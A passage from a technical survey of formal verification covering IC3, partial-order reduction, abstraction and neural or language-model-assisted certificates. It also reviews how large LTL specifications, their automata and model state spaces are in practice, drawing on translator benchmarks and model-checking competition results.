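Many tools are designed for safety requirements, but they can also check liveness if the search for a loop is converted into a search for a bad state. The conversion adds a second copy of every state bit and two flags. At any step, the system may save its current state in the copy, and the first flag records that it has done so. The second flag records whether the automaton has visited an accepting state since then. A state is bad if it equals the saved state and the second flag is on.

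In the lock example, the system can save (tt, N), pass through (tc, N) and (ti, N), and return to (tt, N). The starving run becomes a five-step path to a bad state. For 100 processes, the construction raises the number of bits from 202 to 406, which roughly squares the number of possible states. That is too many for a state-by-state search, but a symbolic tool only has to handle twice as many variables.

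Another method, k-liveness, counts visits to accepting states. If no run visits them more than k times, no run visits them infinitely often, so the requirement holds. The tool tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each attempt is a safety check with a small counter. The method works well if a small k is enough.

### Inductive invariants and IC3

The informal proof for the lock uses an inductive invariant, a condition that holds in every initial state and that every step preserves. By induction, it holds in all reachable states, so if it also implies the safety requirement, the requirement holds. A SAT solver can check all of this by examining single steps, however long the runs are.

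Mutual exclusion is true of the lock but is not inductive by itself. Consider a state in which process 1 is critical, process 2 is trying and the lock is free. No run reaches this state, but mutual exclusion alone does not exclude it, and from there process 2 can take the lock. The proof needs one extra condition for each process i:

if process i is critical, the lock is taken.

Together with mutual exclusion, these conditions are inductive:

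- A request changes neither the lock nor the set of critical processes.
- A process can take the lock only when it is free. The extra conditions then imply that no process is critical, so afterwards exactly one is.
- When a process releases the lock, mutual exclusion implies that no other process is critical. Afterwards none is, and the lock may safely be free.

For 100 processes, the proof has 100 extra conditions and 4,950 pairs of processes that must not be critical together. An invariant can also allow unreachable states. With two processes, the one used here allows 12 of the 18 possible states, although only eight are reachable. In the other four, the lock is taken but no process is critical. The proof still holds because no violation is reachable from these states.

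In 2011 Aaron Bradley published IC3, an algorithm that finds such invariants and is also called property-directed reachability. IC3 keeps a series of conditions F₀, F₁, F₂, …, where Fᵢ is true in every state reachable within i steps and usually in others too. When it finds a state that satisfies the last condition and leads to a violation in one step, it checks whether any state that satisfies the previous condition leads there in one step. If so, it repeats the check for that earlier state, and a chain that goes back to an initial state is a real counterexample. If not, it adds a clause that excludes the state and as many similar states as possible. When two neighbouring conditions become equal, they form an inductive invariant.

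IC3 is powerful because it can exclude many states at once. On the lock, it might first find the unreachable state above. It can then drop the irrelevant details from that state's description and exclude every state where process 1 is critical and the lock is free. With 100 processes, this one clause excludes 3⁹⁹, or about 10⁴⁷, states. One such clause for each process completes the proof.

Another way to strengthen the induction is to assume that the requirement holds in several consecutive states instead of one. This window has to be longer than any path of unreachable states that satisfies the requirement and then violates it. On the lock with 100 processes, such a path can contain 99 requests before a second process becomes critical, so mutual exclusion needs a window of 101 states. With the 100 extra conditions, one state is enough. Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From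 Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* that no window helps if the unreachable states contain a loop with an exit to a violation, unless the check also forbids repeated states. Without that restriction, an extra condition has to break the loop.

Every true safety requirement has an inductive invariant, since the set of reachable states is one. But as Ding and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that a small or easily found one exists. Under the usual complexity assumptions, some true requirements have no small invariant. If they all had one, a nondeterministic program could guess it and check it with a few SAT queries, which would place every PSPACE problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

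### Partial-order reduction and abstraction

Partial-order reduction exploits steps whose order makes no difference. *On-the-fly Unfolding with Optimal Exploration for Linear Temporal Logic Model Checking* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three threads carry out one assignment each: x := 1, y := 2 and z := x. The assignments can happen in six orders, but only the order of x := 1 and z := x affects the result. The program therefore has two partial-order runs, each of which stands for three ordinary runs.

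In the lock model, the first 100 requests are independent. An ordinary search visits all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of idle and trying processes, but a reduced search can follow one order of requests through 101 states. The order in which processes take the lock matters, so the search must still consider those choices separately. The truth of the formula must also not depend on which of the merged orders occurs, so the tool by Li and colleagues checks LTL without X.

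Li and colleagues store the runs in an unfolding, a graph that records which events depend on which and can be exponentially smaller than M. Building it the traditional way requires solving an NP-complete problem for each event added. Their method avoids this by exploring each partial-order run once, and it outperformed the model checkers SPIN and DiVinE on their benchmarks.

The saving disappears when every step affects every other, for example when all threads write to one variable. Burch and colleagues add that the method does not help with synchronous circuits such as their pipeline, where all parts move at once, so there is no interleaving to reduce.

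Abstraction merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to the requirement. To check that processes 1 and 2 are never in their critical sections at the same time, a tool can replace the other 98 processes with a single fact, whether one of them holds the lock. The reduced model has 12 states: four with the lock free, four with another process holding it, and two each with process 1 or process 2 holding it. The number of states is the same for three processes as for 100, and by symmetry the result of the check applies to every pair.

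The simplified system must allow every run of the original, so that any LTL formula that holds on all runs of the simplified system also holds on all runs of the original. It may also allow runs that the original does not, so a violation may be spurious. Suppose the tool recorded only whether the lock was free or taken, and not which process held it. Some unseen process could then release the lock while process 1 was in its critical section, and process 2 could take it. The tool would have to detect that the original has no such run and add the missing detail.

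Under strong fairness, the 12-state version also fails to preserve the liveness property "process 1 eventually becomes critical", which holds for the original. In the original, the processes eventually run out of requests and the holder has to release the lock. In the 12-state version, a request by one of the other 98 processes changes nothing, so a run can repeat such requests forever while another process holds the lock.

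Finding a good abstraction often takes expertise, and recent work tries to automate it. *NeuroAbs* (2026) uses a language model to propose simplified versions of statements in a hardware design. The solver Z3 checks that each one allows every behaviour of the original, so a bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. An ordinary model checker then runs on the simplified design.

### Learned certificates

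Finding a certificate and checking it are also separate tasks for liveness. The certificate is a ranking function, which assigns a value to every state of the product. The value must never increase along a step, and it must decrease on every step from an accepting state. If the value cannot decrease forever, no run visits accepting states infinitely often, so no run violates the requirement. As with invariants, checking the certificate only requires examining single steps.

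In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a buffer that repeatedly fills from 0 to 7 packets and empties again. It must be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. One violation would be a run in which the buffer is never full again after some point. In the automaton state for that case, the rank is 8 − cnt while the buffer fills and 8 + cnt while it empties, where cnt is the number of packets. The rank falls by one at each step until the buffer is full, when the automaton has no move left.

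A k-liveness proof of the same fact must allow for 14 accepting visits, the length of one full cycle. For a buffer with a 16-bit counter, the proof would have to allow for 131,070 visits, while the rank would need only a different constant. The certificate is short because arithmetic describes the system better than a list of clauses or states does.

Giacobbe and colleagues represent the ranking function with a small neural network that has hidden layers of eight and five neurons. They train it on random runs of the product, then ask a solver whether any step in the product breaks the rules. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and start again. The idea comes from *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021), in which Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert trained networks to prove that programs terminate.

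The method completed 93% of 194 tasks within a limit of five hours each, against 80% for the better of two commercial tools and 60% and 29% for the academic tools nuXmv and ABC. With less than eight minutes per task, it completed as many tasks as nuXmv did with five hours. Training usually took under five minutes, and the solver's check took longer than training on 97% of the tasks, so the main difficulty was checking one step of the system together with the network rather than exploring the system.

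The tasks somewhat favour the neural method, since they come from only ten designs with varying parameters, many of them built around counters. On one design, a VGA display controller, training never succeeded, while the commercial tool completed all ten tasks. On another, a serial transmitter, the neural method took minutes, while the existing tools finished in under a second. A large enough network could in principle store a rank for every state, but Giacobbe and colleagues consider this impractical except for toy systems.

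The 2024 method of Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues could not prove safety requirements because it could not exclude unreachable states. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, their 2025 paper, added inductive invariants. Its example is a 6-bit counter c that starts at 0 and must stay below 60 until it equals 60. Once the requirement has failed, the automaton stays in an accepting state forever, so no rank can keep falling there. The invariant excludes that state, and elsewhere the rank 61 − c is enough while the counter rises. A 64-bit counter would need the same proof with a larger constant.

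How much faster the new method was on 634 tasks depended on the kind of requirement. For requirements that combine safety and liveness, it was faster than the leading tools on 61% of tasks, and at least 10,000 times faster on 27%. For pure safety requirements, it only matched them, since all the tools finished 80% of those tasks in under a second.

Other recent work looks for certificates that are simpler or easier to find. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (2026) replaces one complicated ranking function with several simple ones, which reduces computation time. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the ranking function and send any errors found by a verifier back to the model. They obtained verified functions for 333 of 358 terminating C programs.

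Ding and colleagues used language models to find invariants for industrial hardware. Their system, AFRA, proposes extra conditions and passes them to a commercial model checker, Jasper. The language model receives any failed induction steps and revises its proposals. On 587 safety requirements from 13 families of designs, AFRA proved 80.5% on average across the families, compared with 36.4% for the same language model in a standard coding tool and 3.2% for Jasper alone.

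Results on industrial designs show how much the invariant matters. Ding and colleagues timed ten tasks on which AFRA proved every requirement. Jasper alone found no full proof of any of them in 12 hours, but with AFRA's conditions it proved each in 1.6 to 21 minutes. The proofs used an average of about 100 extra conditions in four of the five design families and 994 in the fifth. The designs and requirements were the same in both cases, so neither |M| nor |φ| explains the difference.

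These times exclude the search for the conditions, which is usually the harder part. With the search included, AFRA typically took about an hour for each task it solved. In one training task, 57 conditions were inductive only together, so leaving out any one made all the others fail. A design's size was a poor predictor of its difficulty. AFRA proved all 104 requirements of a design with 68,400 lines of code, but only 37% of those for OpenPiton, an open-source processor whose test designs had at most 16,200 lines.

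## How large specifications and their automata are in practice

Lichtenstein and Pnueli's defence of LTL depends on the claim that engineers check short formulas. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett tested the related claim that people use only a small part of what temporal logic can express. They collected 555 requirements written for model checkers and similar tools, and 92% fitted one of eight simple patterns.

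### The survey of 555 requirements

The requirements came from at least 35 sources. Dwyer and colleagues searched published papers, wrote to researchers and mailing lists, and added student projects from two runs of a graduate course. The systems included hardware and communication protocols, avionics, operating systems and databases. The requirements were written in LTL, CTL, regular expressions and other notations.

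Each pattern has a scope, the part of the run in which the requirement must hold. It can be the whole run, the part before an event r, the part after an event q, or every stretch that begins with q and ends with r. If r never comes after q, the "until" scope in the table still covers the rest of the run, while the "between" scope doesn't.

| Pattern | Whole run | Before r | After q | Between q and r | After q until r | Total |
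|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response: every p leads to a later s | 241 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 245 |
| Universality: p always holds | 110 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 119 |
| Absence: p never happens | 41 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 9 | 85 |
| Existence: p happens at some point | 12 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 26 |
| Precedence: p happens only after s | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Response chain: response for sequences of events | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
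| Precedence chain: precedence for sequences of events | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bounded existence: p happens a limited number of times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No matching pattern | | | | | | 44 |
| Total | 438 | 8 | 25 | 29 | 11 | 555 |

Response, universality and absence make up 81% of the sample. When the scope is the whole run, these three patterns and existence need at most two temporal operators in LTL, so the factor 4ᵏ in the time bound is at most 16. This applies to 404 requirements, or 73% of the sample.

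Dwyer and colleagues recorded the pattern of each requirement but not its length. The p and s in a pattern can stand for long combinations of propositions, so a formula with two temporal operators could still have a hundred symbols. The length of these combinations doesn't raise the exponential factor.

In the survey, response requirements outnumber absence and universality requirements combined, 245 to 204. Most response requirements are liveness properties, which tools must check by searching for loops. Rozier and Vardi (2012), in *Deterministic Compilation of Temporal Safety Properties in Explicit State Model Checking*, instead call safety properties "arguably the most used formal specifications" in real systems.

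### Sampling and classification

Of the requirements, 304 came from Dwyer, Avrunin, Corbett, their collaborators and their students, and the other 251 came from other people. The four largest groups (response, universality, absence and no match) rank in the same order in both sets, so the main result doesn't depend on the authors' own habits.

The 92% figure is somewhat generous. It includes about ten requirements that were clearly wrong as written but whose intended meaning fitted a pattern, and 49 that fitted only after Dwyer and colleagues added two new variants of the response pattern. In one variant, a third event must not occur before the response, and in the other, the response must come at the next step. Without these 49, the share is 83%.

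Of the requirements, 139 came from people in the authors' circle who already had the pattern system, and all 139 fitted it. Without them, 372 of the remaining 416 (89%) fitted, so the sample is still fairly uniform.

A comparison of requirements from Dwyer and colleagues' own group casts more doubt on the claim that requirements are naturally short. Before the pattern system existed, 5% of the group's requirements had a scope other than the whole run. Afterwards, 33% did, and chains of events appeared for the first time. The later requirements may have come from different kinds of projects, but Dwyer and colleagues also suggest that analysts who have templates are more likely to use complex patterns. If so, some formulas were short because longer ones were hard to write.

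### From a sentence to an automaton

An example from the paper shows how hard this can be. After someone calls an elevator to a floor, it may arrive at that floor at most twice before it opens its doors there. In LTL, with "at" for "the elevator is at the floor", the rule is

G((call ∧ F open) → ((¬at ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((at ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((¬at ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((at ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ (¬at U open)))))))))).

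Each U covers one stage of the elevator's movements: away from the floor, at it, away, at it again, and away. The doors may open at any stage. The formula has 40 symbols and seven temporal operators, so the general bound allows a factor of 4⁷ = 16,384.

The automaton for the violation needs only eight states. It waits for a call, tracks the elevator through three arrivals and the two departures between them while the doors stay closed, and then waits for the doors to open. Allowing one more arrival would add 15 symbols and two temporal operators to the formula, which would multiply the bound by 16, but add only two states to the automaton.

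The next table compares the elevator rule with some simpler patterns. The last column gives the number of surveyed requirements with the same pattern and scope.

| Requirement | LTL formula | Symbols | States for the violation | Survey count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | G¬p | 3 | 2 | 41 |
| Response | G(p → F s) | 5 | 2 | 241 |
| Precedence | F p → (¬p U (s ∧ ¬p)) | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| Precedence between q and r | G((q ∧ F r) → (¬p U (s ∨ r))) | 12 | 4 | 0 |
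| Elevator rule | as above | 40 | 8 | 1 |

A run violates precedence over its whole length if p happens before any s. The automaton stays in one state while neither happens and moves to an accepting state when it reads p. When precedence applies only between q and r, the automaton must also read a q before the p and an r after it, which takes two more states.

All of these automata are small because a violation is a single series of events, and the automaton needs about one state for each stage. Tracking which combination of several events has happened makes some automata exponentially large, but these never have to do it. The 429 whole-run requirements with the patterns response, universality, absence, existence or precedence make up 77% of the survey, and an automaton with two or three states is generally enough for each.

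### Building only the states a formula needs

A formula can have a small automaton even if the program that translates the formula is slow or produces a much larger automaton. The general construction from consistent sets of subformulas has this problem.

Gerth, Peled and colleagues, in *Simple On-the-fly Automatic Verification of Linear Temporal Logic* (1995), replaced it with a construction that starts from the formula and creates states as it needs them. As in Demri and Gastin's later translation, each state records only what the run still has to satisfy. For p U q, the steps are:

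1. The program splits the starting obligation into two states. State A requires q now and nothing later, and state B requires p now and p U q next.
2. State A's successor has no obligations, so it accepts anything and loops to itself.
3. State B's successor has the obligation p U q again. The program splits it as before, finds that both results already exist, and adds edges to A and B instead of creating new states.

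Gerth and colleagues' program for translating LTL formulas into automata discards a state at once if it would require both p and ¬p. They compared their method with an older construction on seven formulas. Their automata had between three and 22 states, and the older construction's had between eight and 114. For GF p → GF q, a typical fairness condition, the number of states fell from 114 to nine.

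The older method ran out of memory on ¬(FF p ↔ F p), and the new method produced an automaton with 22 states. One state with no accepting run would be enough, because FF p and F p are equivalent and the formula is therefore false on every run. Removing the unnecessary states requires simplifying the formula before the translation or the automaton after it.

### Alternating automata and fairness

The model checker SPIN adopted the construction of Gerth and colleagues. It worked well on simple requirements but badly on fairness assumptions. In 2001 Gastin and Oddoux, in *Fast LTL to Büchi Automata Translation*, tested SPIN and other tools on the violation of a response requirement under n fairness assumptions:

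¬((GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ) → G(q → F r)).

The program LTL2BA first builds an alternating automaton, which can move to several states at once, all of which must accept the rest of the run. This suits conjunctions, since a separate state can check each conjunct. For GF p, one state stays active forever and, whenever p is false, activates a second state that stays active until p is next true. The automaton needs only one state for each temporal subformula, so it has at most |φ| states.

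LTL2BA then converts this into an ordinary automaton whose states are sets of the alternating automaton's states, which can bring back the exponential growth. For n fairness assumptions, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of events still to come, and twice as many states because the automaton also records whether the violation has begun. Most of these states are redundant. GF p₁ always requires p₁ to happen again, so it makes no difference whether one more p₁ is already due. States that differ only in this way have the same outgoing moves, so LTL2BA merges them as soon as it creates them, leaving two states instead of 2ⁿ⁺¹.

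This compact form marks transitions rather than states as accepting and has a separate mark for each event that must recur. Most model checkers at the time took an ordinary Büchi automaton as input, and converting to one raises the number of states from two to about n + 2. For ten assumptions, the formula has 22 temporal operators. The bound is then 4²², or about 18 trillion states, but 12 are enough.

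The table gives the time in seconds to translate the formula on a workstation with one gigabyte of memory. Wring is another translator from the same period.

| Fairness assumptions | SPIN | Wring | LTL2BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 170 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 9,600 | 110 | 0.06 |
| 5 | no result | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 6 | no result | 8,400 | 4.0 |
| 8 | no result | no result | 360 |
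| 10 | no result | no result | 36,000 |

With four assumptions, SPIN needed almost three hours and nearly all of the computer's memory to build the automaton, before checking any system. LTL2BA took a fraction of a second, but its time also grew exponentially and reached ten hours with ten assumptions. The final automaton was small in every case, so all the time and memory went into constructing it.

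Even a very short formula could take a long time to translate. LTL2BA took 20 minutes on ¬(p₁ U (p₂ U (… U p₈))), which has 16 symbols.

Gastin and Oddoux write that model checking very often involves fairness formulas, usually with more than five assumptions, but they give no count. None of the eight patterns in the 1999 survey has the form "if these fairness assumptions hold, then the requirement holds". Such formulas may be among the 44 that matched no pattern, or engineers may have given the fairness conditions to the tool separately, as Emerson and Lei's method allows. The survey may also have missed formulas that SPIN users needed but did not write, because in 1998 they could hardly have checked a formula with five fairness assumptions.

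### Simplification in Spot

Spot, an open-source library started in 2003, combines these ideas with many simplifications. *LTL Translation Improvements in Spot 1.0* (Duret-Lutz, 2014) describes simplifications made before, during and after the translation.

Spot rewrites the formula before translating it. For example, it replaces FF p with F p, so it has no difficulty with the formula that the older construction could not handle. The choice of rewriting rules affects the size of the automaton. The weak until a W b, a natural way to write precedence, means that a holds until b does, or forever if b never holds. SPIN rewrites it as (a U b) ∨ G a. A direct translation of that formula has four states, because the automaton must guess at the start whether b will ever hold. Spot treats W as a separate operator and needs only two states.

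Some rewriting rules that look helpful can make the automaton larger. Spot used to replace F(a ∧ GF b) with the equivalent F a ∧ GF b. An automaton for the first form can stay in its initial state, nondeterministically choose when to leave as a occurs, and track b only after that. An automaton for the second form must track both from the start, which can require more states, so Duret-Lutz removed the rule.

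During the translation, Spot represents each state's outgoing transitions by a binary decision diagram. It merges states with the same diagram because they accept the same continuations. Afterwards, it removes states that cannot lead to acceptance. It also merges two states when one accepts every run that the other does, under conditions that ensure the automaton still accepts the same runs.

The smallest automaton is not always the best for the search. If an automaton has two possible moves on the same letter, each system step with that letter leads to two steps in the product. In a test on 92 formulas, Duret-Lutz used a technique that reduced this choice, which cut the number of product states by only 0.33% but the number of transitions by 40%. But removing all choice can make the automaton much larger. For G p₁ ∨ … ∨ G pₙ, an automaton that guesses which proposition will always hold needs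 n + 1 states, while a deterministic one needs 2ⁿ − 1. Spot therefore lets the user ask for either a small automaton or a deterministic one.

### Measured sizes

Duret-Lutz compared Spot with other translators on 184 formulas: 92 from the literature and their negations. Of the 92, 55 are pattern templates by Dwyer and colleagues. Each translator had ten minutes per formula. To estimate the effect on model checking, Duret-Lutz combined every automaton with a random system of 200 states. The table gives totals for all the formulas that each tool translated. The results for ltl3ba, a faster successor to LTL2BA, are for its basic setting for small automata.

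| Translator | Formulas translated | States per automaton | Total translation time | Transitions in the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN 6.2.2 | 173 | 12.5 | 964 seconds | 10.0 million |
| LTL2BA 1.1 | 184 | 5.5 | 0.7 seconds | 5.6 million |
| ltl3ba 1.0.1 | 184 | 4.4 | 1.0 seconds | 4.4 million |
| Spot 1.0 | 184 | 3.7 | 4.5 seconds | 2.4 million |

With an average of 3.7 states per automaton, the formula multiplies the number of states by less than four. Spot was slower than LTL2BA but took only about 25 milliseconds per formula, and its products had fewer than half as many transitions. On a system with a hundred million states, the extra milliseconds would be negligible next to that saving. Duret-Lutz warns, however, that random systems don't behave like real models.

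Each template appears once in the set, but engineers use the simple ones far more often. The automata for the requirements in the survey therefore probably average fewer than 3.7 states. The set is less informative about unusually long requirements, because researchers chose many of its formulas to test translators, not to represent current projects.

Random formulas give similar averages. Gastin and Oddoux generated 200 formulas of size 10, for which LTL2BA produced automata with 4.5 states on average. The largest had 39 states, so short formulas usually, but not always, have small automata.

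Translators became considerably better at handling fairness conditions, but large conjunctions of them could still be slow. In 2009, LTL2BA and an early version of Spot took hours or days on some formulas from five families whose smallest automata were known. By 2014, Spot found the smallest automaton for all 100 formulas tested in a total of 150 seconds. A conjunction of 20 fairness conditions took 90 of those seconds, while ltl3ba translated it in 42 seconds.

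Some formulas have no small automaton for a translator to find. *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* gives the example F(p₁ ∧ F q₁) ∧ … ∧ F(pₙ ∧ F qₙ), in which each pᵢ must happen and qᵢ must happen with it or later. For each pair, the automaton must track whether neither event, only the first or both have occurred, so it needs 3ⁿ states. With ten pairs, the formula has 59 symbols and the automaton has 59,049 states. Another formula, used to stress-test translators, describes an n-bit counter that runs through all its values, and its automaton has n · 2ⁿ states. Most of the translators that Duret-Lutz tried could not translate the four-bit version in 15 minutes, although its automaton has only 64 states.

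### Recent versions of Spot

Since then, work on Spot has moved beyond translation for model checking. In *From Spot 2.0 to Spot 2.10* (2022), Duret-Lutz, Renault and colleagues describe new support for games, circuit synthesis and many kinds of acceptance condition. They also mention two limits that indirectly show how people use the library. Spot numbers an automaton's states with 32-bit integers, which allows billions of states, and this "has never been a problem so far". By default it also allows 32 acceptance marks, which users can easily exceed. A formula with many fairness conditions can need one mark for each, so it can exceed this limit even when the number of states is not a problem.

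The preference for marks on transitions now has a theoretical justification. According to *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words* (2025), moving the marks from states to transitions never requires an extra state, but finding the smallest automaton when moving them from transitions to states is NP-hard.

*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) introduces a faster translation, released in Spot 2.15, for obligations, which are Boolean combinations of safety requirements and requirements that something happens at least once. For formulas whose syntax places them in this class, Spot can guarantee the smallest possible deterministic automaton. In tests on 494 such formulas from the literature, with a limit of 60 seconds each, the new version clearly improved on earlier ones. Of the 55 templates in the 2014 comparison, 40 are obligations. The most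 common requirement in the 1999 survey, G(p → F s), is not an obligation, because p can occur infinitely often and each occurrence needs a response. The guarantee therefore does not cover it, but its automaton has only two states.

Other tools now rely on existing translators. *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis* (2026) presents MoAT, a verifier for programs with unbounded data, which gets its automata from libraries such as Spot. MoAT's whole analysis took 1.11 seconds on average, so translation cannot have taken long on its benchmarks.

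### One long formula or many short ones

A large specification often consists of many short formulas. The *Survey of Property Specifications*, the Property Specification Patterns project's online collection behind the 1999 paper, includes the requirement that pressing the button on a landing eventually brings the lift there with its doors open. According to a note, the entry stands for a class of requirements, one for each floor. Another entry applies to every server in a distributed system.

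A model checker can check requirements separately, so checking a lift with 20 floors takes only 20 quick searches. The 1999 survey counts all 20 requirements as one, which doesn't affect the length of a formula but understates the size of the specification.

Separate searches are not possible in synthesis, where a program tries to construct a system that satisfies the specification instead of checking an existing one. Two requirements that are each achievable may be impossible to meet together, so the program has to consider all the requirements at once. *Fast Translation from LTL to Büchi Automata* (2014) points out that checking whether any such system exists also requires considering them together, and that the formula can become very large because it has to include every constraint on the system's behaviour.

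For the lift, an automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which every call gets a response has to keep track of which floors still have an unanswered call. With 20 floors there are 2²⁰ possibilities, so it needs more than a million states. The specification is the same as in model checking, but this automaton describes all the requirements together rather than one violation at a time.

In hardware assertion languages, text length is a poor guide to automaton size for another reason: PSL and SystemVerilog Assertions let engineers write a delay as a number. The limit of 1,000 clock cycles on a response, which is long to write in plain LTL, takes a few words and a numeral in SystemVerilog, but the automaton for its violation is no smaller. Changing the limit to 10,000 adds one digit to the text and multiplies the number of states by ten. According to Duret-Lutz and colleagues, Spot has supported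 some PSL operators since 2012 and SystemVerilog's delay syntax since 2019.

Tools that write formulas for people could also weaken the old observation that formulas are short. NASA's requirements tool FRET translates restricted English into temporal logic, and language models can do something similar with ordinary prose. An engineer who doesn't have to write or read the elevator formula has less reason to avoid it. The use of limited scopes rose from 5% to 33% after Dwyer and colleagues introduced templates, a simpler aid, which suggests that the effect of these tools could be substantial.

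Machine-written specifications can also grow in number rather than length. For example, Ding and colleagues' system AFRA wrote many extra conditions for hardware proofs. These conditions describe what is true in every reachable state, so they need no temporal operator except G, and the automaton stays tiny.

### What a new survey would have to measure

The 1999 survey is strong evidence that most individual requirements at the time had small automata, and the translator benchmarks are consistent with this. The evidence is much weaker for requirements with many assumptions, and the survey predates PSL, SystemVerilog Assertions, FRET and formulas written by language models.

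A better survey would start from the jobs that engineers run, since the formula in a paper may omit fairness conditions that the tool had to handle. For each job, it would record the number of temporal operators, the number of assumptions, and the size of the automaton for the negated formula after simplification. It would also compare translation time with search time, and the number of states in the product with the number in the system alone. The ratio of product states to system states shows the formula's effect on the search better than the automaton's size does, because even with a thousand-state automaton, the product might have only twice as many states as the system if the system's behaviour rules out most combinations.

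The sample would have to include complete projects, so that one requirement repeated for 500 components counts as 500 checks. The most important jobs to include would be those that failed or that engineers simplified to make them run, because leaving them out would make formulas look easier to check than they are.

Part of this work would be easy, because Dwyer and colleagues put the descriptions of all 555 requirements online, and a program such as Spot could translate the LTL formulas among them in seconds. Industrial assertions are harder to obtain because companies rarely publish their designs. Without the designs, a count of assertions could not show how much each automaton enlarges the search.

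## How large models are and where tools stop

Most of the automata in the last section had only a few states, so most formulas can increase the work only by a small factor. If the work depends mainly on the model, adding a component should slow a check far more than changing the formula does, and tools should fail on particular systems whatever the formula. A few studies measure the first effect directly. Competition results are relevant to the second, but they count failures without separating the causes.

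### The shape of state spaces

In *Properties of State Spaces and Their Applications*, Pelánek measured 120 state spaces from a public collection of models that includes mutual exclusion algorithms, communication protocols, controllers and puzzles. Each had fewer than 150,000 states, because the analysis took a lot of computing.

A typical state space had about three transitions per state, so |M| is only about four times the number of states, and the number of states is a fair substitute for it. In principle, 100,000 states could have ten billion transitions, and an algorithm linear in |M| would then be slow even on a system with few states.

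The state spaces were also shallow. In all but three, every state was within 300 steps of the initial state, and larger systems were not clearly deeper. Shallow state spaces help breadth-first symbolic search and bounded model checking of safety requirements, but systems with long counters are still deep.

In the state spaces Pelánek examined, either one strongly connected component contained nearly all the states or every component was small. A tool that searches for fair violating loops one component at a time will therefore often have to search a single component almost as large as the system, unless the automaton splits it into smaller ones.

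Pelánek also found many "diamonds" in state spaces that averaged more than two transitions per state. In a diamond, two steps lead to the same state in either order, and partial-order reduction can save work there.

Data on much larger systems come from the Model Checking Contest, a yearly competition. *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2026) uses 281 of its state spaces, which range from 2 to about 10²⁵⁴ states. Only 18 of them came from industry. In this sample, the average number of transitions per state grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of states.

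This happens because people build large systems from components. A system of s components with d states each has n = dˢ states. If each component takes part in a limited number of actions, the number of actions available in a typical state grows in proportion to s, and so to log n. The lock follows this rule, with 1.75 transitions per state for two processes, 6.25 for ten, and about 51 for 100.

Pelánek's nearly constant average is compatible with this, because the logarithm grows by a factor of only 2.6 between 100 and 150,000 states. The fit to the contest data is loose but reasonable. After division by log n, the middle half of the values lie within a factor of 2.15, and the extremes within a factor of 100.

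Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg then defined a random system with these proportions. Each possible transition exists with a probability proportional to (log n)/n, and each proposition is true in each state with a fixed probability, all independently. For any fixed LTL formula, the probability that such a system satisfies it tends to 0 or 1 as n grows. If the system has exactly one initial state, the probability still converges, but the limit can lie between 0 and 1. For example, the system satisfies the formula p exactly when p is true in that state, which has a fixed probability.

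Computing the limit is NP-hard for LTL and takes linear time for CTL. The size of the system no longer matters at the limit, so all the difficulty comes from the formula.

Engineered systems, however, are not random in this way. In a large random system, some reachable state almost certainly makes both c1 and c2 true, so mutual exclusion fails. In the lock, mutual exclusion holds for any number of processes because the designer made the two propositions depend on each other. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg accepts that independence is an oversimplification, and Pelánek had found that real state spaces differ considerably from random graphs. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg suggests using randomly generated systems as benchmarks. These would measure how fast a tool searches, but little of what it gains by exploiting a system's structure.

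### Competition results

The 2026 Model Checking Contest used 147 Petri net models, mostly in several sizes, which gave 1,953 instances. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports limits of 16 GB of memory and 30 or 60 minutes per run. Each instance had two sets of 16 LTL formulas, making 62,496 in all.

| Category | Values requested | Most values from one tool | Share | Given by no other tool |
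|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability formulas | 62,496 | 60,138 (Tapaal) | 96% | 916 |
| LTL formulas | 62,496 | 58,135 (Tapaal) | 93% | 2,755 |
| CTL formulas | 62,496 | 46,079 (Tapaal) | 74% | 13,900 |
| Figures about the state space | 7,812 | 5,490 (tedd) | 70% | 2,085 |

In the last category, tools had to give four figures for each instance, including the number of states. The best tool, tedd, left out 30% of these figures, while Tapaal left only 7% of the LTL formulas unanswered. Tapaal must therefore have answered many formulas on systems that tedd could not fully measure. A tool can settle a formula with a short counterexample or a proof from the structure of the net, but to count the states it has to cover all of them. This supports the view that the number of states is a poor measure of difficulty.

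The LTL share is also higher than the CTL share. CTL's theoretical advantage does not apply here, because the input is a description of the model rather than its full state graph. The two categories also use different formulas, and 30% of Tapaal's CTL answers were found by no other tool, so the gap may be due more to individual tools than to the logics.

The hardware competition gives tools far more computing power, with a limit of one hour and 120 GB of memory per benchmark on a 16-core machine (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*). Bit-level benchmarks describe a circuit one bit at a time, while word-level benchmarks keep its multi-bit values together and can include arrays, which usually represent memories.

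| Track | Benchmarks | Best tool | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, bit-level | 330 | rIC3 | 274 | 83% |
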